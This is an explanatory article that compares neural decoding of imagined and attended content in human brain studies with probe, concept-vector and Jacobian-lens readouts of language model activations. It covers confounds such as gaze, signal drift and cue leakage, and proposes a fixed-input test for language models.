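# Lessons from human neural decoding of imagined and attended content for reading AI internals

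## How decoding works in brains and in language models

Neural decoding is the prediction of what a person perceives or thinks from recordings of their brain activity. The decoder is a function, fitted to data, that takes a recording and returns a label, an image or a sentence. In most experiments the person looks at a picture (the stimulus), and the experimenter can check the decoder's answer against it. It is harder to decode things the stimulus does not determine, such as which of two overlapping pictures someone attends to, what object they imagine, or what words they say silently. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, now similarly search a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, for content that the model represents but does not write.

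Two experiments with fruit make the parallel concrete. Coutanche (2014), in *Using Fruits and Veggies to Break Down How We Remember*, describes a study in which people lay in a brain scanner and looked for a lime, a tangerine, a carrot or celery. The screen showed only coloured noise, like the static on an old television. The object did appear in the static eventually, but the researchers analysed only the brain activity from before that moment. From this activity a decoder could predict which item the person was holding in mind, though in just one region, the left anterior temporal lobe. (Strictly, the task was to search for the fruit and not to imagine it.)

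In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting hanging crookedly on a wall. When they read the model's activations partway through the word "crookedly", the top-ranked word was "orange".

Neither the static nor the sentence about the painting contains any fruit. But in both experiments the instruction, or cue, had named the fruit shortly before, so a decoder might pick up only a trace of the cue.

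### What the recordings contain

The survey *Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Using Deep Learning* explains that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures variations in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. These variations follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes typically two or three millimetres wide, each of which pools a very large number of neurons. One trial gives a list of numbers, one per voxel.

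Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltages produced by large groups of neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields those neurons produce, from outside the head. Both follow changes from one millisecond to the next, which fMRI cannot do, but tissue and bone blur the electrical signal, and muscle and eye movements contaminate it. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) found no EEG or MEG study that had reconstructed an imagined picture and scored the result against a real one. Researchers can, however, use EEG and MEG to tell categories of imagined content apart. They often first reduce the recording to the strength of the signal in one frequency band, because imagined content shows up more in ongoing rhythms than in responses locked to a particular instant.

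Intracranial electrodes sit inside the brain and can record single neurons. They give a much cleaner signal than fMRI but sample only a tiny part of the brain. Surgeons implant them in people with epilepsy to locate seizures, and choose where to place them based on the patient's treatment. In Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026), patients looked at objects and then imagined some of them while electrodes recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, a region important for recognising things. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons became active again during imagining, with responses similar to those during viewing, and the researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects.

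Researchers usually record a language model's residual stream. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token. The layers in between do the computation that leads to these scores, and a researcher can save the whole vector at every layer and position. In decoding, this vector plays the same role as the list of voxel values.

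### The linear decoder

Most decoders in both fields are linear. They multiply each recorded number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, add up the results, and compare the total with a threshold:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

The decoder's answer is, for example, "lime" if $s$ is above zero and "tangerine" otherwise. Fitting the decoder means choosing the weights and the constant $b$ so that the answers match the known labels on a set of training trials. The researcher then tests it on trials not used in the fitting.

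Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, use an example with two voxels to show that the weights do not mean what they seem to mean. Put numbers on it. Voxel 1 averages +1 when the person thinks of a lime and −1 for a tangerine. Voxel 2 averages 0 for both, so on its own it carries no information about the fruit. Both voxels have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is correlated at 0.8, as it might be if the same head movements disturbed both. The best linear weights here come from a standard formula, Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference between the two class averages by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix:

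$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{lime}} - \mu_{\text{tangerine}}) \propto (1,\ -0.8)$$

On a lime trial with strongly negative noise, voxel 1 might read −0.5 and voxel 2 −1.4. Voxel 1 alone would give "tangerine", but the two together give −0.5 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.62, which is above zero and therefore decodes as "lime". Over many trials, voxel 1 alone is right 84 percent of the time and the pair is right 95 percent of the time.

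So a voxel that carries no information about fruit gets a weight almost as large as the one that does, because it helps to cancel noise. A map of decoder weights therefore doesn't show where the content is. The same is true of language models, even though their activations can be read without an instrument. Everything else a model represents at a given token, such as grammar, spelling or the painting on the wall, varies from text to text and is noise for a fruit decoder.

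An encoding model does the reverse of decoding and predicts the activity from a description of the content. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011) treats the two as complementary operations. Decoding tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activity, regardless of what else the activity reflects, while encoding tests how much of the activity the feature explains. A feature can therefore be easy to decode even if it explains very little of the activity.

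### Labels, candidates and pictures

Decoders differ in how much they have to get right. A classifier picks from a fixed set of labels, and *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* notes that it can predict only the categories in its training data. Identification means finding the right item in a list of candidates, which may include items absent from the training data. Encoding models are good at this because the researcher can use them to predict the brain response to every candidate, then pick the one whose prediction is closest to the measured response. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants recalled one of five memorised artworks, and an encoding model fitted on seen pictures identified the recalled artwork among random photographs well above chance.

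Reconstruction is the most ambitious kind of decoding. The decoder produces a picture or a sentence without choosing from a list. This can reveal far more of what the brain activity contains, but most such decoders also use a prior, or built-in knowledge of what pictures or sentences usually look like. A good-looking result may therefore reflect the prior more than the brain activity.

These scores can only be judged against chance, the score that guessing would get. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, a brain-imaging study, trained classifiers to tell six stimuli apart, and they were right on 63 percent of single trials. This is a strong result because guessing among six gives 16.7 percent. With two options, 63 percent would be modest, and in a short experiment it could be luck, since guessing gets at least 26 out of 40 two-way trials right about 4 percent of the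 time. Chance also changes when the labels are unbalanced. If 80 percent of the trials are limes, a decoder that always answers "lime" scores 80 percent.

Decoding imagined content usually requires cross-decoding, which means training a decoder in one condition and testing it in another. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) gives an example in which a researcher trains a classifier on activity in a brain region while people look at apples and bananas. The researcher then tests it on activity in the same region while people touch the fruits. If the classifier can still distinguish apples from bananas, the region represents them in a similar way whether the person sees or feels them.

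Coutanche and Thompson-Schill used the same method to isolate colour. They trained a decoder to tell limes from tangerines, then tested it on celery and carrots. In a region that processes colour, the decoder grouped celery with limes and carrots with tangerines. Colour is the likely basis, because celery and limes differ in shape and taste. In a region that processes shape, decoders grouped carrots with celery instead.

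Failed cross-decoding is harder to interpret. In one study that Kaplan and colleagues review, people either made or watched the gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Activity in one part of the parietal cortex distinguished the three gestures within each condition, but a decoder trained on one condition failed on the other. Two separate populations of neurons mixed together in that area would produce this result, but so would a weak method. A later study that selected its voxels differently did find cross-decoding there.

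### From brain decoders to model readouts

In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) credit the technique to neuroscience, citing brain-decoding work by Cox and Savoy in 2003, Kamitani and Tong in 2005, and Mitchell and colleagues in 2008. Several machine-learning groups then applied it to artificial networks, with four papers in 2016 alone. Machine-learning researchers call such a decoder a probe. A linear probe uses the formula above, with activations in place of voxels.

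The debate over how powerful a probe should be also carried over from neuroscience to language models. Neuroscientists call the problem "decoding from the retina". Everything a person recognises by sight passes through the retina first, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle find cats and dogs in retinal activity, but this wouldn't show that the retina recognises cats. The same applies to the early layers of a network. Very flexible probes can even memorise random labels. Researchers usually restrict the probe to a weighted sum, arguing that a downstream neuron or layer could compute such a sum itself. Ivanova and colleagues accept this as a reasonable stand-in for downstream computation, but note that the real operations, in dendrites and between a network's layers, are mostly nonlinear. Even a sensible probe shows only that information is available, not that it is used. In one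 experiment they cite, probes recovered a property that had no bearing on the task, because the researchers had inserted it at random into half of the inputs.

A probe needs labelled examples. A concept vector needs much less. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the recipe. Take a list of words and, for each, give the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}." Record the activations at the last token before the model's reply begins. Then subtract the average over the other words:

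$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} h_k$$

Here $h_c$ is the activation for the concept of interest and the $h_k$ are the activations for the $N$ others. Lindsey used 50 words. The subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as someone asking a question, and leaves a direction specific to the concept. A researcher can read with this vector by measuring how closely another activation points in its direction, or write with it by adding it to the activations while the model runs, which Lindsey calls concept injection.

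In the two-voxel example, a concept vector is the difference between the averages. It would give voxel 2 a weight of zero, so its accuracy would be 84 percent instead of 95. But its direction describes how the activity changes with the concept, which a fitted probe's weights may not do.

The third readout is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces and which produced "orange" in the citrus experiment. It uses no labels at all. The idea is to nudge the residual stream slightly at some layer and see how the model's later output changes. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: each entry gives the change in one output number per small change in one input number. The researchers compute it from layer $\ell$ at token position $t$ to the final layer at the same position and every later one, $t'$, and average over positions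 and over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \geq t}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this averaged matrix and then apply the model's own last step, a normalisation followed by the matrix $W_U$ that turns vectors into scores for tokens:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

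The result is a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to say each token, now or later. Apart from the normalisation, this is one linear decoder per token. The decoders' weights come from the model's own internal connections, whereas a probe's weights come from labelled trials. Averaging over prompts matters because the effect of nudging the activation in a single prompt combines a general disposition to say "orange" with the particular role oranges play in that prompt.

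An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the last step directly. It works well in late layers, where the two lenses agree closely, but degrades in earlier ones. The basic J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it switches to predicting the next token. The J-lens also illustrates the difference between decoding and encoding, because the words it finds may be informative even though they leave out most of what is in the activations. When the researchers approximated activations by combining a small number of J-lens directions, typically no more than 25, the combination never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

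A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into a written description or answer. It is the counterpart of image reconstruction in brain decoding and calls for the same caution, because it can draw on its own training to write a plausible description whatever activations it receives.

### What a complete recording changes

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists ways artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Most are directly relevant to decoding.

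| | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | High on single fMRI trials, so experimenters average repetitions | No recording noise; other content in the activations still varies |
| Number of trials | 432 per person, viewing and imagery together, in the NSD-Imagery dataset (Zhang and colleagues) | Millions of inputs are feasible (*Interpretability vs Neuroscience*) |
| Completeness | Pooled blood signals, blurred fields outside the head, or a few neurons | Every activation at every layer and token |
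| Exact repeatability | None: people tire, learn and move | The same text gives the same activations, apart from rounding |
| Ease of intervention | Magnetic or electrical stimulation, both coarse | Researchers can add, remove or swap a chosen direction |
| Independent reports | People can describe what they imagined and how vividly | Models can answer too, but unreliably |

People have the advantage in the last row. A participant can report afterwards that the lime never came to mind, or that it was faint, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that reported vividness tracks how much imagery and perception overlap in the brain. When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models tested, it detected and correctly named them on only about 20 percent of trials, even at the best layer and strength. Newer models may do better. However, injection lets researchers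 know what is in the system because they put it there, which is mostly not possible in neuroscience.

Decoding from a language model mainly avoids the problem of weak signal, and with it the need to average over trials. In a study of imagined faces, *Reconstructing faces from fMRI patterns using deep generative neural networks*, each participant chose one face and imagined it for 12 seconds at a time, about 52 times on average. The researchers averaged the responses before decoding, so each data point took over ten minutes of imagining. If the face in the participant's mind changed during that time, the average hides it. A model needs only one pass through the text. The J-lens also uses averaging, but to separate a general disposition from the details of one prompt.

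Labels remain a problem because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, nobody observes the imagined content in an imagery experiment. The experimenter knows only the cue and uses it as a stand-in for that content. In the citrus experiment, the label "citrus" likewise records what the researchers asked for, not what the model did.

Labels can also line up with something irrelevant. In an early EEG dataset with 40 image classes, the images were shown in blocks by class, so any slow drift in the signal over the session also marked the class. A reanalysis found that accuracy fell to chance when the images were shown rapidly in mixed order. The equivalent for a model would be a set of prompts in which all the "fruit" examples share a template or a typical length, which a probe would then use to classify them. Clean recordings probably make this problem worse, because no noise hides a small but consistent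 difference in wording.

Another problem is leakage, where information about the answer reaches the decoder by a route other than the content under study. In the largest public EEG dataset on imagery, people see the target picture for four seconds before each four-second imagery period, so a decoder may be picking up the brain's lingering response to the picture. In a language model, the cue does not fade, because the words "citrus fruits" stay in its context for the whole task. The transformer's attention operation (which moves information between token positions and has little to do with attention in people) can retrieve them at any point. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mentioning a concept could prime it in the J-lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, and recording every activation does not separate the two effects.

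Transfer between conditions is also still a problem in language models. Researchers derive a concept vector from prompts that name the concept, then use it to look for the concept where the model is not writing about it. This is cross-decoding, much like training a decoder on seen fruit and testing it on imagined fruit. It can fail in the same way if the model represents a concept differently when reading about it than when holding it in the background. With noiseless data from both conditions, researchers will find such a failure sooner than they would with fMRI, but they still have to collect both sets of data and run the test.

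## Decoding attended content while the input stays the same

A decoder that outputs "lime" while a person looks at a lime may be responding only to the image. To rule this out, experimenters show two things at once and change only which one they tell the person to attend to. If the same overlapping images of a lime and a tangerine appear in every trial, and the decoder's output still changes with the instruction, the images cannot explain the change.

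This argument depends on the input staying the same. Even if the screen doesn't change, the image on the retina does when the person moves their eyes towards the attended object. Several recent studies of attention decoding have found that such changes explain much of the reported accuracy.

### Overlapping stripes, dots and voices

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kamitani and Tong (2005) fitted a decoder to fMRI activity from people looking at gratings (patterns of parallel stripes), shown one at a time in one of eight orientations. Then they superimposed two gratings at right angles and asked people to attend to one of them. Attention shifted the activity in early visual areas towards the pattern for the attended orientation, so the decoder tended to pick that one. This happened even in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

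The result is strong because the decoder learned from single gratings, with no instruction to choose between two, so it could not learn a trace of that instruction. A decoder trained on the overlapping gratings could have used anything that differed between the two instructions, including a habit of looking slightly to one side. Other researchers have repeated the training step. In *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, decoders distinguished the orientations of single gratings in V1, V2 and V3, with 77 percent accuracy in V1.

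*Near-random connections support top-down feature-based attentional modulations in early sensory cortex* describes an experiment in which Serences and Boynton (2007) showed people two overlapping fields of dots to the left of where they were looking, one moving at 45 degrees and the other at 135. A cue in the centre told them which field to attend to. Brain areas that respond to that part of the visual field responded more strongly to the attended direction. Areas that respond to empty parts of the visual field also showed a modest effect of the attended direction. There were no dots at those locations to cause this effect, but eye movements could in principle explain it, since eyes drifting along with the attended dots would shift the image across the whole retina.

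Mesgarani and Chang (2012) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to two speakers at once and attended to one. They used the responses to the mixture to reconstruct a spectrogram, which shows how strong each sound frequency is at each moment. This resembled the spectrogram of the attended speaker alone. A classifier trained only on single speakers could also identify the attended speaker and words. According to the review *Listening in complex acoustic scenes*, several studies find that attended speech is enhanced in secondary auditory cortex but not in primary auditory cortex, and that the enhancement appears more than 100 milliseconds after the sound. Whether researchers can decode attended content can therefore depend on where and when they record, which for a language model means which layer and token they decode from.

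### When gaze and time stand in for attention

Engineers would like to do the same with EEG, so that a hearing aid could amplify whichever speaker its wearer is listening to. One method, stimulus reconstruction, estimates how the loudness of the attended speech rises and falls:

$$\hat{s}(t) = \sum_{c}\sum_{l} d_c(l)\,x_c(t+l)$$

Here $x_c(t+l)$ is the voltage at electrode $c$ a short delay $l$ after the sound, and $d_c(l)$ is a fitted weight. The decoder then correlates the estimated curve with each speaker's actual loudness curve and picks the speaker with the higher correlation.

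Direct classification predicts from the EEG alone whether the person is listening to the left or the right. It can work on a few seconds of data or less, whereas reconstruction quickly loses accuracy as recordings get shorter. But the classifier can also use anything besides attention that differs between the two conditions.

*EEG-based decoding of the spatial focus of auditory attention* (Rotaru, Geirnaert and colleagues) tested what information such classifiers use. Sixteen people heard two Dutch science podcasts at once, one on each side, and listened to one of them. The podcasts swapped sides halfway through each ten-minute trial. In one condition, a video of the attended speaker stayed on the same side as the voice, so people looked where they listened. In the other three, the screen showed the video moving randomly, showed a crosshair moving randomly, or was black.

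The researchers tested a linear classifier on listeners it had not been trained on. It was right 69.5 percent of the time when people looked towards the voice. In the other conditions it scored between 50 and 57 percent, which was not significantly better than guessing. Gaze probably explains the difference, and a classifier that used only the electrodes around the eyes also beat chance when the video was on the same side as the voice. But people found that condition the easiest, so they may also have attended better.

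When Rotaru and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same listener, accuracy was 64 to 71 percent in all four conditions. Removing eye-movement signals from the EEG in three different ways made almost no difference, which they took as evidence that the classifier was also using brain signals of attention. But these tests didn't rule out that it was using drift in the EEG over time. Each trial had one five-minute stretch of listening to the left and one of listening to the right, so a classifier could identify the side by recognising which stretch a segment came from, without detecting attention. When they trained on one trial and tested on another from much later in the session, accuracy fell to between 41 and 45 percent.

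They could raise accuracy again, to between 65 and 77 percent, with an algorithm that sorted each test trial's segments into two groups. This is weak evidence of attention, because they used the correct answers to decide which group was "left", and drift alone could separate the first half of a trial from the second. In the journal article on this experiment, *What are we really decoding?* (2024), the team emphasized gaze and these "trial fingerprints" much more, and warned that deep networks are probably even more vulnerable to them.

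Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem with time in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*. In earlier datasets, people attended to the same one of four directions for ten trials in a row. Yan and colleagues used the same speech recordings but shuffled the order of the directions. The accuracy of one deep network, STANet, fell from 92.3 to 29.1 percent, where chance is 25 percent.

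They then gave the shuffled trials meaningless labels, with 0 for the first ten trials, 1 for the next ten, and so on. A second network, a convolutional neural network (CNN), predicted these labels with 64.1 percent accuracy. Yan and colleagues had kept training and test trials separate, but separating them does not help when neighbouring trials share a label.

| What changed | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it | Chance |
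|---|---|---|---|
| New listeners look towards the voice, or elsewhere (Rotaru and colleagues) | 69.5% | 50–57% | 50% |
| Test segments come from the training trials, or from another trial (Rotaru and colleagues) | 64–71% | 41–45% | 50% |
| Directions come in blocks, or shuffled: STANet (Yan and colleagues) | 92.3% | 29.1% | 25% |
| Directions come in blocks, or shuffled: CNN (Yan and colleagues) | 82.5% | 29.4% | 25% |

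Some of the drop in the last two rows may be real. The blocked and shuffled recordings came from different experiments, and Yan and colleagues found more consistent brain rhythms in the blocked one. This may be because people attend more steadily when the task stays the same. The results with meaningless labels are stronger evidence, because those labels had nothing to do with attention.

Stimulus reconstruction still worked in both experiments. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in its performance between blocked and shuffled trials. Geirnaert, Rotaru and colleagues (2024) reported in *Linear stimulus reconstruction works on the KU Leuven audiovisual, gaze-controlled auditory attention...* that it beat chance in every condition of the podcast data. It also worked on new listeners, even when the training data came from a different dataset. This is evidence against the explanations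 given by developers whose classifiers failed on the podcast data, who had blamed the data or suggested that the participants could not follow the instructions. The KU Leuven researchers who recorded the podcast data note that various published algorithms do not do significantly better than chance on it, particularly when the gaze target moves.

Reconstruction is probably more robust because it has to match the moment-to-moment changes in one podcast's loudness and not the other's, and looking left for five minutes does not produce that match. But Rotaru and colleagues cite evidence that small eye movements follow attended speech more closely than ignored speech, so part of the match could still come from the eyes.

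Gaze also confounds the decoding of visual attention, but does not fully explain why decoding works. In *EEG-based Decoding of Selective Visual Attention in Superimposed Videos* (2024), EEG was no better than eye-movement measurements at showing which of two overlapping videos a person attended to. EEG decoding still worked after the researchers statistically removed the measured eye-movement signals, although these did not capture everything about the eyes. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* (2026) controlled for gaze more directly by having 14 people keep their eyes still. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. It was also lower for objects further from the centre of view, so a weak signal may reflect an object's position rather than a lack of attention.

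### Right answers from the edges of the stripes

A decoder can also be right for a different reason than the experimenter assumes. Researchers had commonly assumed that orientation decoding in V1 picks up neurons that prefer particular orientations. But *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* explains that these neurons form columns only 0.7 to 0.8 millimetres wide, much narrower than a typical voxel, which raises the question of how fMRI could detect them.

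Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) offered a different explanation in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. A grating usually ends at the border of a circular window, and the change in contrast there produces its own response. The strength of this response depends on the angle at which the stripes meet the border. Vertical stripes run into the border at the top and bottom of the circle but run alongside it at the left and right, while horizontal stripes do the reverse. Each orientation therefore produces a different large-scale pattern of responses, which is easy to detect in voxels. Roth and colleagues simulated this effect in a model of V1 and confirmed the model's predictions with fMRI. They concluded that edges can entirely determine the orientation preferences that fMRI measures.

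Other evidence suggests that edges are only part of the explanation. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* reports large-scale orientation preferences in responses to natural scenes as well. In *Framing orientation selectivity*, a commentary on the edge result, de Lange and Ekman (2018) describe the debate as ongoing.

In Kamitani and Tong's experiment, both gratings and both sets of edges were present whichever grating people attended to, so the instruction must still have caused the change in the decoder's output. But we can no longer conclude that attention strengthened the responses of neurons that prefer the attended orientation, because it might have strengthened responses along parts of the border.

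A probe for past tense in a language model could similarly be detecting words like "yesterday". Using the same passage in every condition rules out differences in such words, but it does not show what the probe detects.

### One passage, two questions

The closest published equivalent for language models is an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study that introduced the J-lens. The researchers asked Claude either to predict the next word or to name some property of the text, then gave it the same short passage. Predicting the next word requires sensitivity to the property but not naming it. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's label was among the J-lens's top ten words.

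In one example, the passage called for an adjective next. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When asked which part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and adjective-related words appeared at three positions in the passage. In another example, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. In four more examples, covering dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, the label appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked for the next word, and at several when it was asked to name the property. The next word fitted the property every time, so the model was using the property under both questions.

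The passage was therefore more strictly fixed than a picture is when the viewer's eyes can move. But the question before it changed, and the transformer's attention operation can bring information from the question into every token of the passage. A naming question about parts of speech might raise "adjective", "noun" and "verb" together, whatever the passage contains. The researchers counted only the correct label, so their result does not rule this out.

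Other experiments in the same study suggest it could happen. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With lists of 80 words from a single category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few words, including words the model had not reached yet. A prompt can also raise a false label. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens.

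Wrong labels also appeared when the model silently counted the characters in a line of text. For a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". For Claude Opus 4.5, 14 to 56 percent of the numbers that ranked first were correct, depending on how the researchers worded the task. Most of the wrong numbers in the example are close to 40, which a general boost to all numbers would not explain.

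Some evidence also suggests that priming is not the full explanation. In one experiment, a prompt described two strategies, repeating the last choice or switching, and said that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the one that fitted the outcome appeared strongly in the J-lens. So the J-lens can separate a correct label from a wrong one of the same kind. We don't yet know whether it does so for "adjective" and "noun", and checking for "noun" in the top ten would not be enough to find out.

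For example, suppose "adjective" has a J-lens score of 3 under the next-word question, "noun" has a score of 2, and a word needs 5 to reach the top ten. If the naming question adds 2.5 to every grammatical term, "adjective" rises to 5.5 and "noun" to 4.5. Only "adjective" now appears in the top ten, even though its lead over "noun" is still 1.

Another possible explanation is that the model is preparing its answer. The J-lens ranks words that the model is disposed to say later, and only the naming question requires it to say "adjective". By contrast, neither instruction in Kamitani and Tong's experiment asked subjects to name only one of the gratings.

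An experiment on line length partly addresses this. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters in a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the passage. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model answered just "F". So numbers can appear even when the model is not about to say one. However, this count included any two-digit number, whether or not it was correct.

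A model can also represent a property when the label for it is missing. In the same study, a sentence that really was in the past tense moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show mathematically that the J-lens favours what they call coherent features, roughly directions along which small changes grow in a consistent way as they pass through the network. The J-lens might therefore miss a feature that is not coherent in this sense, even if the model uses it.

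### How to run a fixed-input test on a language model

A better test would use a passage with two properties and ask the model about one or the other, just as the human experiments present two gratings or two voices and ask people to attend to one. Each question then serves as a control for the other.

1. Write passages that vary in two independent properties, such as tense (past or present) and spelling (British or American). Use all four combinations, and don't name either property in the passage.
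2. Put a question about tense or about spelling before each passage. Use several wordings of each, with the same number of tokens. Either leave out the possible answers or include all of them, so that the question doesn't favour one.
3. Save the activations at the passage tokens, at every layer. Then repeat this with the question after the passage. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the activations must now be the same for both questions, apart from rounding. If they aren't, there is a mistake in the setup.
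4. Use a decoder that has not learned from these questions. This could be the J-lens, or a probe fitted to other passages with no question before them, much as Kamitani and Tong fitted theirs to single gratings.
5. Score every label of the same kind, not just the correct one, and calculate the correct label's lead:

$$L = s_{\text{correct}} - \text{mean}(s_{\text{wrong}})$$

6. Compare the lead for tense when the question is about tense with the lead when it is about spelling. Also compare how often the correct tense outscores the wrong one, averaging over past and present passages. A boost that multiplies every score would widen the lead but would not change this accuracy.
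7. Repeat the test with answers that do not name the property, for example "A" for past and "B" for present, and swap the letters on half the runs. This separates representing the tense from preparing to say its name.
8. If the probe was fitted to prompts from the test itself, try fitting it to a meaningless label too, such as which wording of the question came before the passage. Success would mean that a probe can recognise the prompt from the passage tokens, just as Yan and colleagues' network could recognise a trial's place in the session.

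If a question about tense raises both "past" and "present" without favoring the correct one, it has only primed words about tense. If it favors the correct label, even when the answer is just a letter, it has changed how the model represents this particular passage. Running a probe alongside the J-lens helps show what kind of change this is. If only the J-lens result changes, the model probably represented the tense under both questions, and the question affected how readily the model could put it into words.

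## Decoding imagined content without picking up the cue or the stimulus

When people attend to one of two overlapping gratings, both gratings are on the screen, so the experimenter can describe them exactly. But only the participant has access to an imagined lime. The experimenter labels the trial "lime" because that was the instruction, even though the participant may have pictured a lemon, half a lime on the rim of a glass, or nothing.

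A decoder that outputs "lime" on such a trial may be reading something else that correlates with the label, such as the brain's response to the word on the screen, the trace of a picture the person saw moments before, or a bodily habit like moving the eyes in a particular way.

A decoder can correctly identify what someone is trying to imagine even if they have no mental image of it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, in which a decoder could identify what they were trying to imagine from activity in V1. In people with ordinary imagery, but not in those with aphantasia, these patterns resembled the patterns from looking at the same things.

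### Where the content comes from

How serious each alternative is depends on where the imagined content comes from. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources.

| Source | What the person does | What a reconstruction can be scored against | What else a decoder may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Holds on to a picture from the same trial | The picture from seconds earlier | The lingering response to that picture |
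| Recall | Retrieves a picture learned before the session, on a symbol | The learned picture | The symbol |
| Generation | Makes up an image from a word or description | Usually only the word | The word |

In a maintenance experiment by Harrison and Tong (2009), people saw two gratings one after the other, then a number telling them which one to remember. During the blank delay, a decoder could pick the remembered orientation from activity in early visual areas with more than 70 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. Both orientations appeared on every trial, so a lingering response to the pictures would not favour the right one. The number alone didn't identify the orientation either, because the order of the gratings varied. This design would work on language models too. But the participants were remembering something they had just seen, so Zhang and colleagues count such experiments as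 a borderline case of imagery.

Generation, which is what most people mean by imagination, is hard to isolate. In one fMRI dataset, participants closed their eyes and imagined any example of a named category. But the researchers had shown them pictures from each category beforehand, so participants may have recalled one of those instead of generating their own. Showing a picture within the trial creates a separate problem. In one EEG study, people saw a picture of an animal or tool for 0.6 seconds and then imagined an example of their own. Although the imagined content was new, the signal could still contain a response to the picture.

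Zhang and colleagues found that imagery reconstructions had been scored against an image only when people were recalling something, never when they were generating new content. They suggest asking people to imagine new combinations of familiar parts, such as a red circle above a blue square, because the researcher can then draw the target without showing it to them. Another option is to have each person imagine "lime" several times and check whether their reconstructions resemble each other more than they resemble other people's.

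### The proxy gap

Scoring a reconstruction against the cue introduces an error that Zhang and colleagues call the proxy gap. Let $\hat{I}$ be the reconstruction, $I_c$ the picture that stands in for the imagined content, and $s$ what the person really imagined. For any measure of distance $d$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\left|\,d(\hat{I}, I_c) - d(\hat{I}, s)\,\right| \le d(I_c, s)$$

The left side is the error from using the wrong target, and it is at most the distance between the stand-in and the real content. If the learned picture is 4 units from the reconstruction and 3 units from what the person imagined, then the reconstruction is between 1 and 7 units from what the person imagined. In practice, nobody can measure the distance between the learned picture and the imagined one. Similarity scores, such as human ratings or accuracy at picking the right picture from a pair, have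 no general bound of this kind.

More trials don't help, because the error is systematic. Someone may imagine limes greener than the picture on every trial. A decoder that recovered this person's imagined lime perfectly would then score lower than one that recognised the cue and drew the learned picture.

The proxy gap is smallest for maintenance, larger for recall and largest for generation. The risk of decoding a leftover response to a picture is highest for maintenance and lowest for generation, so experimenters who reduce one problem tend to make the other worse. Language-model researchers also face a proxy gap, because their concept vectors come from prompts that name the concept.

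### Eyes and eyelids

Mostert and colleagues (2018) used MEG to record people holding a grating in mind and mentally rotating it. Decoders appeared to follow the remembered orientation over time, but gaze recordings showed that people's eyes had moved systematically with the remembered content. The team concluded that these movements had contaminated the decoding, and published the original analysis anyway to show how easily it could have led to a wrong conclusion. As a remedy, they trained decoders on separate trials designed to capture the response to a visible grating without such eye movements.

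Imagining may cause these eye movements. If so, the decoder correctly identified the imagined content, but its success was poor evidence that the brain's visual representations encoded that content.

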